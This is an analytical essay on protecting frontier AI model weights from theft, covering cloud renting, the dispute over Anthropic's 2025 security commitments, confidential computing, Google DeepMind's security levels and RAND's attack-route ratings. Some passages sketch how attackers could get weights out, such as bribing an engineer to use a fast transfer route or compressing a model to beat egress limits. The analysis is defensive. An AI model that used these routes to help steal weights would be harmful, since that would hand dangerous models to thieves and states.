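### The case for renting

A young company that rents from Google gets guarded buildings, servers with verified start-up and a round-the-clock security team from its first day. It would need years to build these itself. Renting is therefore the best argument for premise 3, that other developers can build Google's security model in time, because they don't have to build this part.

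Customers can also monitor their cloud provider to some extent. Google Cloud offers logs showing when and why its staff access a customer's data, and customers can require Google's support staff and engineers to get the customer's approval first. Amazon goes further, saying its Nitro servers give no employee, however senior, any way to reach customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

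But a developer that rents computing from Google doesn't get all the security Google applies to itself. Google treats customers' programs as risky and isolates them from its own services and from other customers. It doesn't review the code a developer runs or decide which of the developer's researchers can read the weights. A developer that sets permissions carelessly could therefore have its weights stolen even from a well-secured data centre.

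### More people, more sites and more copies

When a developer rents a data centre, an attacker could reach the weights through the cloud company's administrators, technicians or suppliers. The developer didn't hire these people and may not be able to check who entered a building or whether the access logs are complete. A state that can't recruit anyone at Anthropic could try to recruit someone at one of its suppliers.

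Several of these suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, are also rivals because they develop AI models. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business.

Using several clouds also means keeping several copies of the weights. If each of three clouds has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 3% (1 − 0.99^3). Adding a fourth cloud with a 5% chance raises the total to nearly 8%, most of it from that weakest supplier.

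Anthropic has built software that decides which cloud and which type of chip runs each job. This saves money and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. But if that software can move or start models in every cloud, an attacker who took it over might not need to break into the clouds separately, so it deserves some of Anthropic's strictest protection.

A developer also has to remove its weights when it leaves a rented site. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, which gives Anthropic little reason to install its own cameras and guards there. When Google retires its own encrypted drives, it wipes them in a process with two independent checks and shreds any that fail. A tenant has to trust its landlord to be equally careful, unless it encrypted the files with a key that only it holds, which it can destroy to make them unreadable.

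In principle, a customer as large as Anthropic can demand better security. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic probably had most of its bargaining power before it signed these contracts, because a threat to leave is less convincing from a customer that would still have to pay.

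### The dispute over cloud staff

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced its Microsoft deal, a forum post accused the company of probably breaking its own security policy. The post's argument depends on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May. It promised that models needing AI Safety Level 3 protections would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

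1. The policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic must resist.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

If all four points are right, Anthropic wasn't protected against a group it had promised to resist. Habryka didn't think this was especially reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised. He also suspected, though he wasn't confident, that Microsoft's data centres were weaker than the others and would let in a wider range of attackers. The theft of Microsoft's signing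 key gives this some support, but it involved the company's login system and doesn't show how well Microsoft guards its servers.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the Level 3 requirements covered every cloud deployment. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the scenario was outside the policy's scope, because the May 2025 version had excluded "sophisticated insiders," people who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights." On his reading, this could include people at a cloud company. Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100.

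Habryka's reading of the text is better, because the footnote defining these insiders is attached to the words "internal employees." But Karnofsky's usage isn't unusual in the security industry. Google's definition of insider risk, for example, includes business partners who have or once had authorised access to its systems.

Karnofsky later explained that by "authorised" he had meant people with permission to access the weights themselves. Anthropic still had to resist attacks from partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no such permission. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details and that the judgement wasn't his to make.

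The remaining factual question was whether someone with physical access to a server can extract the weights. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro design and argued that being near a machine isn't the same as having access to its data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic had set out what data centres would need to withstand such attacks, and took it as a sign that data centres didn't yet meet that standard. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a company can recommend measures that some of its suppliers already take.

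The factual question remains open because outsiders can't see the arrangements at each cloud. Anthropic has since rewritten its 2025 policy, which required particular safeguards at each level of capability and promised a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide them in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the most significant update so far and reports that Anthropic now attaches conditions to some of the old commitments. Whether Anthropic broke the 2025 policy is therefore mostly a question about its past promises, though the new policy doesn't change what a technician can do with a server.

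The 2025 policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, so under either reading of what it said about insiders, it did not cover an intelligence agency that recruited a cloud technician.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would let a developer rely less on the cloud's staff. Google uses Titan to check its own servers, and confidential computing lets a tenant run a similar check on a server that belongs to someone else. For a model on a rented machine, it could work like this:

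1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the cloud. The key stays on a system that the developer controls.
2. The rented machine creates a protected area, called an enclave, and loads the program that will serve the model. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of that program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. It includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. This signed report is called an attestation.
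4. The developer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If someone has altered the program, the fingerprints don't match and the developer keeps the key.
5. If everything matches, the developer's system sends the key in a form that only this enclave can open.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory or blocks access to it from outside, so an administrator who tries to copy the memory gets nothing useful.

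Google describes such enclaves as a way to isolate customers even from its own administrators. If the system works as intended, the developer's list of people to trust gets shorter:

| Who might get the weights | Ordinary rented server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's administrators | Must be trusted | No longer need to be trusted with the weights |
| Another customer who breaks out of their part of the machine | Might read the memory | Sees only encrypted or blocked memory |
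| A technician who can tamper with the hardware | Must be trusted | Has a harder job, but may still succeed |
| The chip's manufacturer | Must be trusted | Must still be trusted |
| The developer's staff who control the key or approve the program | Must be trusted | Must still be trusted |

Habryka was arguing about the third row. Confidential computing is strongest against an attacker who works through software, such as a hacker with a stolen administrator account. Someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it has more ways to attack, so the developer still needs guards and cameras. An egress limit also remains useful, because the approved program could contain a flaw that lets an attacker send the weights out of the enclave.

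The technology is no longer experimental. Google was offering it on its rented virtual machines by June 2024, and Nvidia has supported it on AI chips since the H100. But a frontier model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the developer has to verify every chip and protect the connections between them. Encrypting those connections can slow the work. Google encrypts most internal traffic but exempts some high-performance work if the data never leaves the physical security of the building. This is reasonable for Google because it controls the building, but a tenant who doesn't trust the building's staff can't rely on physical security in the same way.

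Anthropic has an additional difficulty because it uses four families of chips. Each needs its own method of attestation, and Anthropic has to track firmware updates and security flaws for all four. If one family's security lags behind, Anthropic can keep its most valuable models off those chips, but it then loses some of the flexibility it bought them for.

Habryka wrote in November 2025 that most of the measures in Anthropic's paper were not yet standard practice in data centres. As of 2026, confidential computing appears to be ready for some services that run finished models, but still unproven in public across whole frontier clusters.

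Research clusters are a worse fit, because attestation compares a program with an approved version, and researchers change their code too often for that. RAND's restricted interface would help, since the enclave would then have to run only the interface, which is a single stable program. Any experiment that needs the raw weights would have to run inside the enclave, where confidential computing would hide the weights from the cloud's staff, but the experiment's code could still read them.

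## What Google DeepMind inherits from Google

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, gets Google's defences by being part of the company, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to copy or rent them. DeepMind is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of how well Google's post-Aurora security protects model weights, although nearly all the evidence comes from Google.

### How DeepMind came onto Google's systems

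Google bought DeepMind, then a London research company, in January 2014. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI team that began inside Google. The merged lab clearly relies on Google's security controls now, though these dates don't show when DeepMind's research came under them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, attributes the protection of weights to Google's Secure AI Framework and "Google's common security infrastructure." That phrase links to Google's public description of its data centres and servers, including the Titan chips. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research group GovAI, notes that the rules now refer to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind."

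The Secure AI Framework is a set of principles that Google also offers to other organisations. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender’s Dilemma* describes it as based on practices the company had already developed. Its six elements, such as "strong security foundations" and "automated defenses," are too general to show how a developer protects model weights.

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes four teams that check whether Google's controls work. One scans for known flaws, including in the systems that train and test models. Another watches for attacks in progress, including attempts to copy AI secrets out of the company. A threat intelligence team studies real attackers, and a red team imitates them to see whether the other defenders notice. When the red team finds a new way in, the scanning team builds an automatic test for it. DeepMind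 didn't have to build these teams from scratch, as a young developer would.

Their work now covers some routes of attack that are specific to AI. Some file formats for models can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so a researcher who downloads a model from an untrusted source could let an attacker onto a research machine. Newer formats hold only the weights and a description of them. Grzelak and colleagues also warn that AI teams' in-house tools for preparing training data often lack robust security.

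Google's documents establish some of what covers Gemini's weights, and the rest is inference:

| Control | Does it cover Gemini's weights? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's common security infrastructure | Yes | Google states it in the 2026 framework |
| Scans of AI training and testing systems | Yes, in general terms | Grzelak and colleagues describe them |
| Alarms for theft of AI secrets | Yes, in general terms | Grzelak and colleagues describe them |
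| Hardware keys and device checks | Almost certainly | Inferred, because Google applies them across the company |
| Binary authorization where Gemini answers users | Probably | Inferred from Google's rules for its other live services |
| Binary authorization where researchers build Gemini | Unclear | Google exempts some experiments |
| A rule that nobody can copy the weights alone | Unclear | Google associates such rules with SL3 and doesn't say that it has reached SL3 |

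The last two rows matter most, because a researcher with direct access to unreleased weights is the hardest person to stop. DeepMind has certainly inherited strong outer defences, but it is much less clear how far Google's restrictions on production systems extend to DeepMind's research machines.

### The security levels in version 3.1

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The current version, 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026. It is built around "critical capability levels," abilities that could let a model cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. For each one, Google recommends a minimum security level based on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, had the same critical capability levels but recommended lower security for three of them.

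| What the model can do | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google's reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2+ | Those people are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2+ | AI can also help defenders, and society can adapt |
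| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2 | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and social defences can work |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | SL3 | SL3 | The model needs other tools and workflows to do this, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | SL4 | Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

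SL2+ is Google's own addition to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives these examples:

- a team that deals only with insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for handling untrusted input
- red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers, including the patient hacking groups that often work for states
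- active searches for intruders, with people ready to respond at any hour

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in OC3, so SL2+ covers many of the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop. But most of the measures SL2+ adds help a company choose its staff, test itself or notice an attack. Google waits until SL3 to add measures that keep one person from acting alone and prevent data from leaving. A developer that took only the SL2+ measures might notice a researcher copying the weights but be unable to stop it. At SL4, Google would also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres.

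None of the first three thresholds requires a security level that should stop a state. Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but expects automated defence to limit the damage. That is risky because a state can use a stolen model the day it gets it, while defenders may need months to install fixes.

Google also sets the security level for weapons risks by the abilities of the people who would use the model, when it ought to depend on the abilities of anyone who might steal it. Google is probably right that a small group seeking a biological weapon couldn't steal the weights itself. But the group wouldn't have to if someone more capable stole them and put them online. Google names such a leak as one of the dangers in the same passage.

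### Why the oldest defences come with modest recommendations

Google recommends SL2+ for a model that could help people build weapons, which seems odd for the company with the longest experience of rebuilding its security after a state attack. Part of the explanation is that these levels are minimums for every frontier developer, not descriptions of Google's own security. Google says its overall posture "may commonly exceed" them. This is believable, since Google already requires two-person approval for many risky commands on its servers, a kind of measure it associates with SL3. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had claimed only that "some aspects" of the company's practices might exceed the baseline. Neither statement specifies a level that Google has reached for its weights.

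The levels also refer to RAND's goals, not its lists of measures. That fits RAND's warning about the lists, but it means outsiders can't check Google's security against a list and have to trust Google's judgement about which attackers it can stop.

Google gives two reasons for not recommending stricter security. One is that it would hinder innovation. The delays in OpenAI's research clusters after the Hugging Face break-in showed that this does happen. The other, which Google DeepMind calls a "collective-action problem," is that tight security at one developer does little good if the others don't follow.

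Better security at Google alone does little to contain a dangerous ability that other developers' models share. As a rough example, if five developers have such models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one loses them is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If only Google cuts its risk to 2%, that chance falls to about 60%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. Google's improvement would help even less if a thief could choose to target the weakest developer.

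The argument holds only if the five models are interchangeable. If Google's model can do something no other model can, a thief who wants that capability has to steal Google's weights, and cutting the risk of that theft from 20% to 2% reduces the risk that the capability is stolen by nine-tenths. A leading developer will sometimes have such a model. Google also has commercial reasons to keep its model from rivals, whatever other developers do.

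Another clause weakens the recommendations. A model that reaches a threshold can stay below the recommended security level if Google judges its existing security adequate on other grounds. Google DeepMind gives the example of security that matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities. Suppose two developers both have SL2 security, and both build models that substantially speed up AI research. Each could cite the other's security as a reason to stay at SL2, although Google recommends SL3 for such models. The first developer to reach a threshold has no comparable model to cite, so the clause weakens the recommendations least when the threshold is new. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

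A more practical worry is that Google may not leave itself enough time. In February 2025 it wrote that the security it might eventually need would "take time" to build. Under version 3.1, however, Google may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, and it sets its early warnings only "marginally earlier" than the thresholds. Isolating weights and securing data centres against an intelligence agency could easily take longer than the warning allows. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google also applies security measures before a model reaches any threshold, as part of normal development. This helps, but the paper doesn't say which measures or how strong they are.

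The GovAI review calls the new version a meaningful improvement and welcomes SL2+, especially because insiders are a growing concern. Its main complaints are about accountability; it doesn't argue that the levels are too low. Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed" but doesn't say when, or what information they would get. The governance section doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a serious weakness for weight security because so much depends on Google's judgement that its protection is "adequate."

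### Employees who misuse a model

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind treats baseline controls "such as background checks and access restrictions" as enough against insider misuse at the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It requires nothing more for now.

This statement comes from the part of the framework about safeguards on a model's use, so it concerns an employee who gets help with a weapon from a model inside Google, not one who copies the weights. Against theft, Google recommends the insider-risk team and the other SL2+ measures.

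Even on the narrower reading, the two controls that Google names matter a lot, because its misuse rules require safeguards on a model's behaviour only before a release outside the company. An employee may therefore be able to use a version that refuses less than the public one, and the baseline controls would be the main obstacle to misuse.

The public record doesn't support much confidence in Google's safeguards against employees misusing its internal models. An employee with permission to use a model could ask it for dangerous help and pass the access checks, just as Linwei Ding did when he copied documents. Google would then have to notice what the employee was asking, and version 3.1 gives no evidence of how well Google can do that.

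### What the Gemini reports say

The recommended security levels apply only once a model reaches a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's main model of late 2025, had reached none. The model came closest on cyberattacks, where it met the early-warning threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also met the early-warning threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

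The biology results depend heavily on where Google sets its thresholds. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, though later analysis found that it hadn't. The model did reach the early-warning threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was newer and notably better on one biology benchmark, but it did not reach that threshold because Google had revised its framework in the meantime. Google DeepMind says the revised version is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept safeguards in place as a precaution. The revision may well be an improvement, but the same company still sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether stronger security is due.

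Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," which suggests that Argon fell short of the SL3 threshold. The report also finds that some parts of AI research are "getting automated," with humans still involved. SL3 could therefore be the next threshold to matter, and a developer that waited for it would have to introduce two-person rules and limits on outgoing data while its researchers were working faster than ever.

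Cyberattacks are the other area to watch. Two weeks after Argon, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model and advertised its state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. If a model like this reached the critical level for cyberattacks, Google would recommend security of at least SL2+. States would have an obvious reason to steal the model, and Google might not be able to stop them even if it met that minimum.

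### What the inheritance costs

DeepMind also inherits the insider risk that comes with Google's size. Google had more than 85,000 employees by 2018. If one employee in 10,000 secretly worked for a state, a company of that size would have eight or nine spies, while a developer with 3,000 staff would have about a 26% chance of having at least one. A short access list removes much of this difference, because most of Google's eight or nine could not reach Gemini's weights. But they would still know the company's internal tools, and they could befriend or trick the people on the list.

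Gemini also has to serve many users. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on the same day. Different products can use the same copy of the weights, since an email service, for example, can send a question to a shared program that runs the model. But more use means more machines that hold the weights and more data that has to leave them.

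Under the earlier limit of 10 megabits per second, a text service that answers ten million people at once would need 1,600 separate groups of machines. A developer with a tenth as many customers could get the same protection with 160 groups.

Shared infrastructure is both the main benefit DeepMind inherits and the largest risk. When Google fixes a flaw in its sign-in system, it protects Gemini and Gmail together, and it can use what it learns from an attack on one product to protect the others. But a flaw Google hasn't found also affects every product that shares the system. Gaia, which the Aurora hackers reportedly stole, and the Microsoft login system exploited in the Storm-0558 thefts were both shared systems. An attacker who took control of Google's sign-in system, or of the software that starts programs on its servers, might not need a separate way into DeepMind.

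Google could reduce this risk by keeping its most valuable weights on separate machines, with their own credentials and a small staff, so that a failure elsewhere in the company wouldn't reach them. DeepMind's researchers would then lose some of the everyday convenience of being part of Google. In version 3.1, isolating the weights first appears at SL4, the level for models that can already do the work of Google's own AI researchers.

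## Which measures matter most against which attacker

Zero-trust access and hardware keys are the best-known parts of Google's rebuild, but both first appear near the bottom of RAND's scale, with a basic form of zero-trust access at SL1 and keys at SL2. A company can have both and still be at a level meant to stop only opportunistic attackers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study, also estimates how well each class of attacker can use each of its 38 attack routes. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues asked experts how likely a single operation was to succeed, and scored each route from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The target is a hypothetical average technology company at SL1, and success means getting closer to the weights, which may be only one step in a theft. The scores therefore show which routes are open before a developer adds stronger defences, but are little evidence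 of how well those defences work.

### The ranking

RAND doesn't rank its measures, and its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which contribute most to security. The ratings below are therefore judgements about how much each measure, if it worked, would hinder each attacker. The numbers in brackets are RAND's scores for the relevant attack route. An asterisk marks a reason that is also a judgement, while the other reasons are based on RAND's scores or security levels.

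| Measure | Criminals (OC3) | Ordinary state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-trust access | High. Criminals are good at widening a small foothold (5) | Medium. It slows the spread, but spies can infect an approved laptop through an unknown flaw (5) | Low. The attacker has a large stock of unknown flaws (5) |
| Hardware keys | High. Tricking staff is one of their two best routes (5) | Medium. Tricking staff gets harder, but other routes work as well (5) | Low. The attacker may never need a login page* |
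| Production lockdown | Medium. Keys and device checks stop many gangs earlier* | High. It keeps a hijacked laptop away from the raw weights* | Medium. It leaves less software to attack, but the attacker may know flaws in the rest* |
| Egress limits | Medium. They give the developer time to notice a gang that gets in* | High. RAND first asks for hardware-enforced limits here | High. A physical limit can hold after the software has failed* |
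| Insider controls | High. Bribes and extortion often work (4), and this class includes disgruntled staff | High. Bribes still work (4), and spies may get a recruit hired (3) | High. Bribes, extortion and planted recruits nearly always work (5) |
| Verified hardware | Low. Digital routes are easier than tampering with a server* | Medium. It hinders tampering, but easier routes remain* | High. The attacker can get past locks and cameras (5), but protected hardware is harder to break (3) |

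These ratings are for weights. For research ideas, insider controls would matter even more and egress limits hardly at all.

### Why the order changes

A crime syndicate scores 5 on only two of RAND's 38 routes, which are tricking staff and turning a small foothold into wider access. Hardware keys and zero-trust access make both much harder, which takes away the syndicate's best routes. An ordinary state operation scores 5 on nine routes and a top-priority one on 20, so the top-priority operation can easily do without two of them.

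Most of the routes still open to a top state involve suppliers, people, hardware, or software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Monitoring and a few added layers of defence can often contain an attacker who knows two such flaws, but RAND warns that an attacker with 50 can defeat the monitoring too. Chinese law requires anyone who finds such a flaw to tell the state before telling the software's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them.

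States also put far more effort into suppliers. RAND cites a press account of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, which no login system would have prevented. They also attacked five of the plant's suppliers.

Planting someone among a company's new hires scores 1 for a syndicate, 3 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the strongest states, proposes five tiers of vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but they are unsure whether it is enough without the government's help.

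Verified hardware is rated high for what it could do against a top state if it worked as intended. Today's chips fall short of that. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the separate main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chipmakers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

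### RAND's priorities

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent tasks that frontier developers had not fully carried out, most of which it thought feasible within about a year:

- write a security plan that covers every likely way of stealing the weights
- keep all copies on a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people who can access them
- harden the interfaces through which people use a model, so that they can't copy it
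- set up a programme against insider threats
- build several layers of defence, in case one fails
- hire outside teams to carry out realistic attacks
- use confidential computing, which RAND considered the hardest of the eight

The list includes neither keys nor zero-trust access, probably because developers already had them to some degree. Several of its tasks restrict access to a single file, which was never the main purpose of Google's rebuild.

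Realistic test attacks also help a developer check a ranking like the one above. At SL3, RAND wants the outside team to have employee credentials and to see the system's design and code, so that it can imitate an insider. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes quarterly attacks led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, using unknown flaws and physical break-ins. He argues that commercial testers can't reproduce what states do. If such a team reached the weights by a route the developer had rated unimportant, the developer would have good reason to change its priorities.

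### What each level adds

RAND introduces most weight-specific measures at SL3 or above. The last column covers only what Google has published, and Google may do more.

| Level | Measure that RAND first asks for | Google's published model |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Staff use the weights only through a copy-resistant interface | Has similar programs for server commands, but describes none for weights |
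| SL3 | Two-person approval and an insider programme | Has both |
| SL3 | An elite outside team that tests the defences | Describes an in-house team |
| SL4 | A hardware-enforced limit on all data leaving the protected machines | Describes no such limit |
| SL4 | Confidential computing | Google offers it to cloud customers |
| SL4 | A delay, such as 24 hours, before changes to the weights' interface take effect | Describes no such delay |
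| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights not in live use | Describes no such network |
| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone | Requires a second person for risky commands |
| SL5 | Hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | Google designs its servers but buys some components |

Most of what Google's model appears to lack is at SL4 and SL5, and concerns physical limits and isolation.

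RAND is also more specific than Google about how many people may have access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

RAND suggests that at SL4, no more than 5% of the weights' size should leave a protected site in a year, though it says the figure needs more research. For the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take the full file. But the site could send answers to only about 16 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, so a public chatbot with a million simultaneous users would need more than 60,000 separate sites, which isn't realistic. A research cluster could work within the limit, but only if its users took out very little data.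 RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher at SL3, and only eight people could use that quota in full under the SL4 limit.

RAND doubts that standard cloud services can isolate weights well enough for SL4. At a minimum, the developer's hardware would need to be in a separate room. This is a problem for developers that rent cloud computing, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

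Even an isolated network can leak. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be isolated. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres therefore includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the developer believes it would hold after all the others had failed. If a top-priority operation had a 70% chance of beating any one layer, it would get through two layers 49% of the time, four 24% and eight 6%. The real chances would be higher if one flaw or one corrupt employee could defeat several layers at once.

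### Two developers with one gap each

A developer that has every measure in the ranking except production lockdown lets its researchers run unreviewed code on machines that hold the raw weights. A gang still has to get past the keys and device checks, and most would probably fail. An intelligence agency is likely to get onto a researcher's laptop eventually, and it can then run any code it likes on those machines.

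The egress limit is now the main obstacle, but it is weaker than it looks because the agency can run a program on the cluster that compresses the model before sending it out. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and Mazeika describe, the 20-year theft would take 15 months, about as long as the SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden. Production lockdown would make that program much harder to run, which supports its high rating against ordinary state operations. The lack of lockdown helps a top-priority operation less, because such an operation might have found a flaw in the reviewed software anyway.

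A developer might have every measure except insider controls, so it doesn't vet or monitor its staff or require a second person's approval. A gang could then bribe an engineer who is allowed to use the fast route for sending new models to other data centres, which bypasses the egress limit. The engineer has a genuine key and an approved laptop, and could use reviewed software to send the whole file within hours to a destination the gang can reach.

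This gap is worse because an attacker with a bribe and no special technical skill could exploit it. The high rating for egress limits therefore also depends on who controls the exceptions. Thiergart and colleagues would remove the fast connection by requiring large transfers to go on encrypted drives, but a single corrupt employee with a drive and its key could still do great damage. Requiring a second person helps in both cases, though a state may be able to recruit two people.

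### The weakest point

A critic could object that any ranking is misleading, because an attacker will look for whatever the developer ranked last. RAND's warning that strength in one category can't make up for a gap in another supports this objection. If a developer has excellent egress limits but no hardware keys, a thief needs only a password to get into the accounts of the staff who control exceptions to those limits.

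The objection is a good reason not to leave any measure out, but no company can build everything at once, and the ratings alone don't determine the order. Keys and device checks should come early even if the developer is mainly worried about a top state, because they cost little and a state will use an easier route if one is open. Reducing the number of copies and the number of people with access should come next, since a developer can't put limits on weights if it doesn't know where they are. The restricted interface and the egress limit can follow.

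RAND generally advises companies to get one security level working well before spending heavily on the next. But it says companies that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones. Verified hardware is the clearest example. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in chips take years to develop, and that an AI developer has to approach chipmakers while they are still designing the chip.

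## How far Anthropic and OpenAI have got

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews place both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. A developer at SL3 can probably keep out crime syndicates, but RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to counter attacks by states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

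Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not even fully at Rand SL-3." She thinks they need to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Those changes could slow research. Rosen also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to." She thinks their spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI.

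Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outside reviewer can miss holes in the defences a company describes as well as defences it keeps secret. The disagreement also matters little for the question about states, because a developer that fully meets SL3 still doesn't claim to be able to stop even a state's ordinary operations.

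The ratings came out two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. Mehta writes that, according to US officials, both Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that can break certain encryption standards. A state would want these results as well as the weights. They may fit in a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect them.

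They could also weaken the defences themselves. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that today's public-key signatures are among the threatened methods. Hardware keys, device certificates and signed software all depend on these signatures. A state that stole or rediscovered a way to forge them might bypass several of the Google-style controls at once, until developers replaced the signatures.

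### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 protections of May 2025 mainly to stop attackers who don't work for a state. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two scales are separate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept the same aim. It covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or a recruited insider
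- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build attacks from unknown flaws
- "sophisticated insiders"

The last term, which also came up in the dispute over cloud staff, is misleading because it depends on access, not skill. A researcher who knows nothing about spying can therefore count as sophisticated.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled researcher. So Anthropic, by its own description, doesn't promise everything SL3 requires, which supports Rosen's judgement. Its two-person approval may still stop many such insiders in practice. But according to the report, Anthropic plans for six kinds of attack, and these don't include bribery or extortion, which RAND treats as a separate category.

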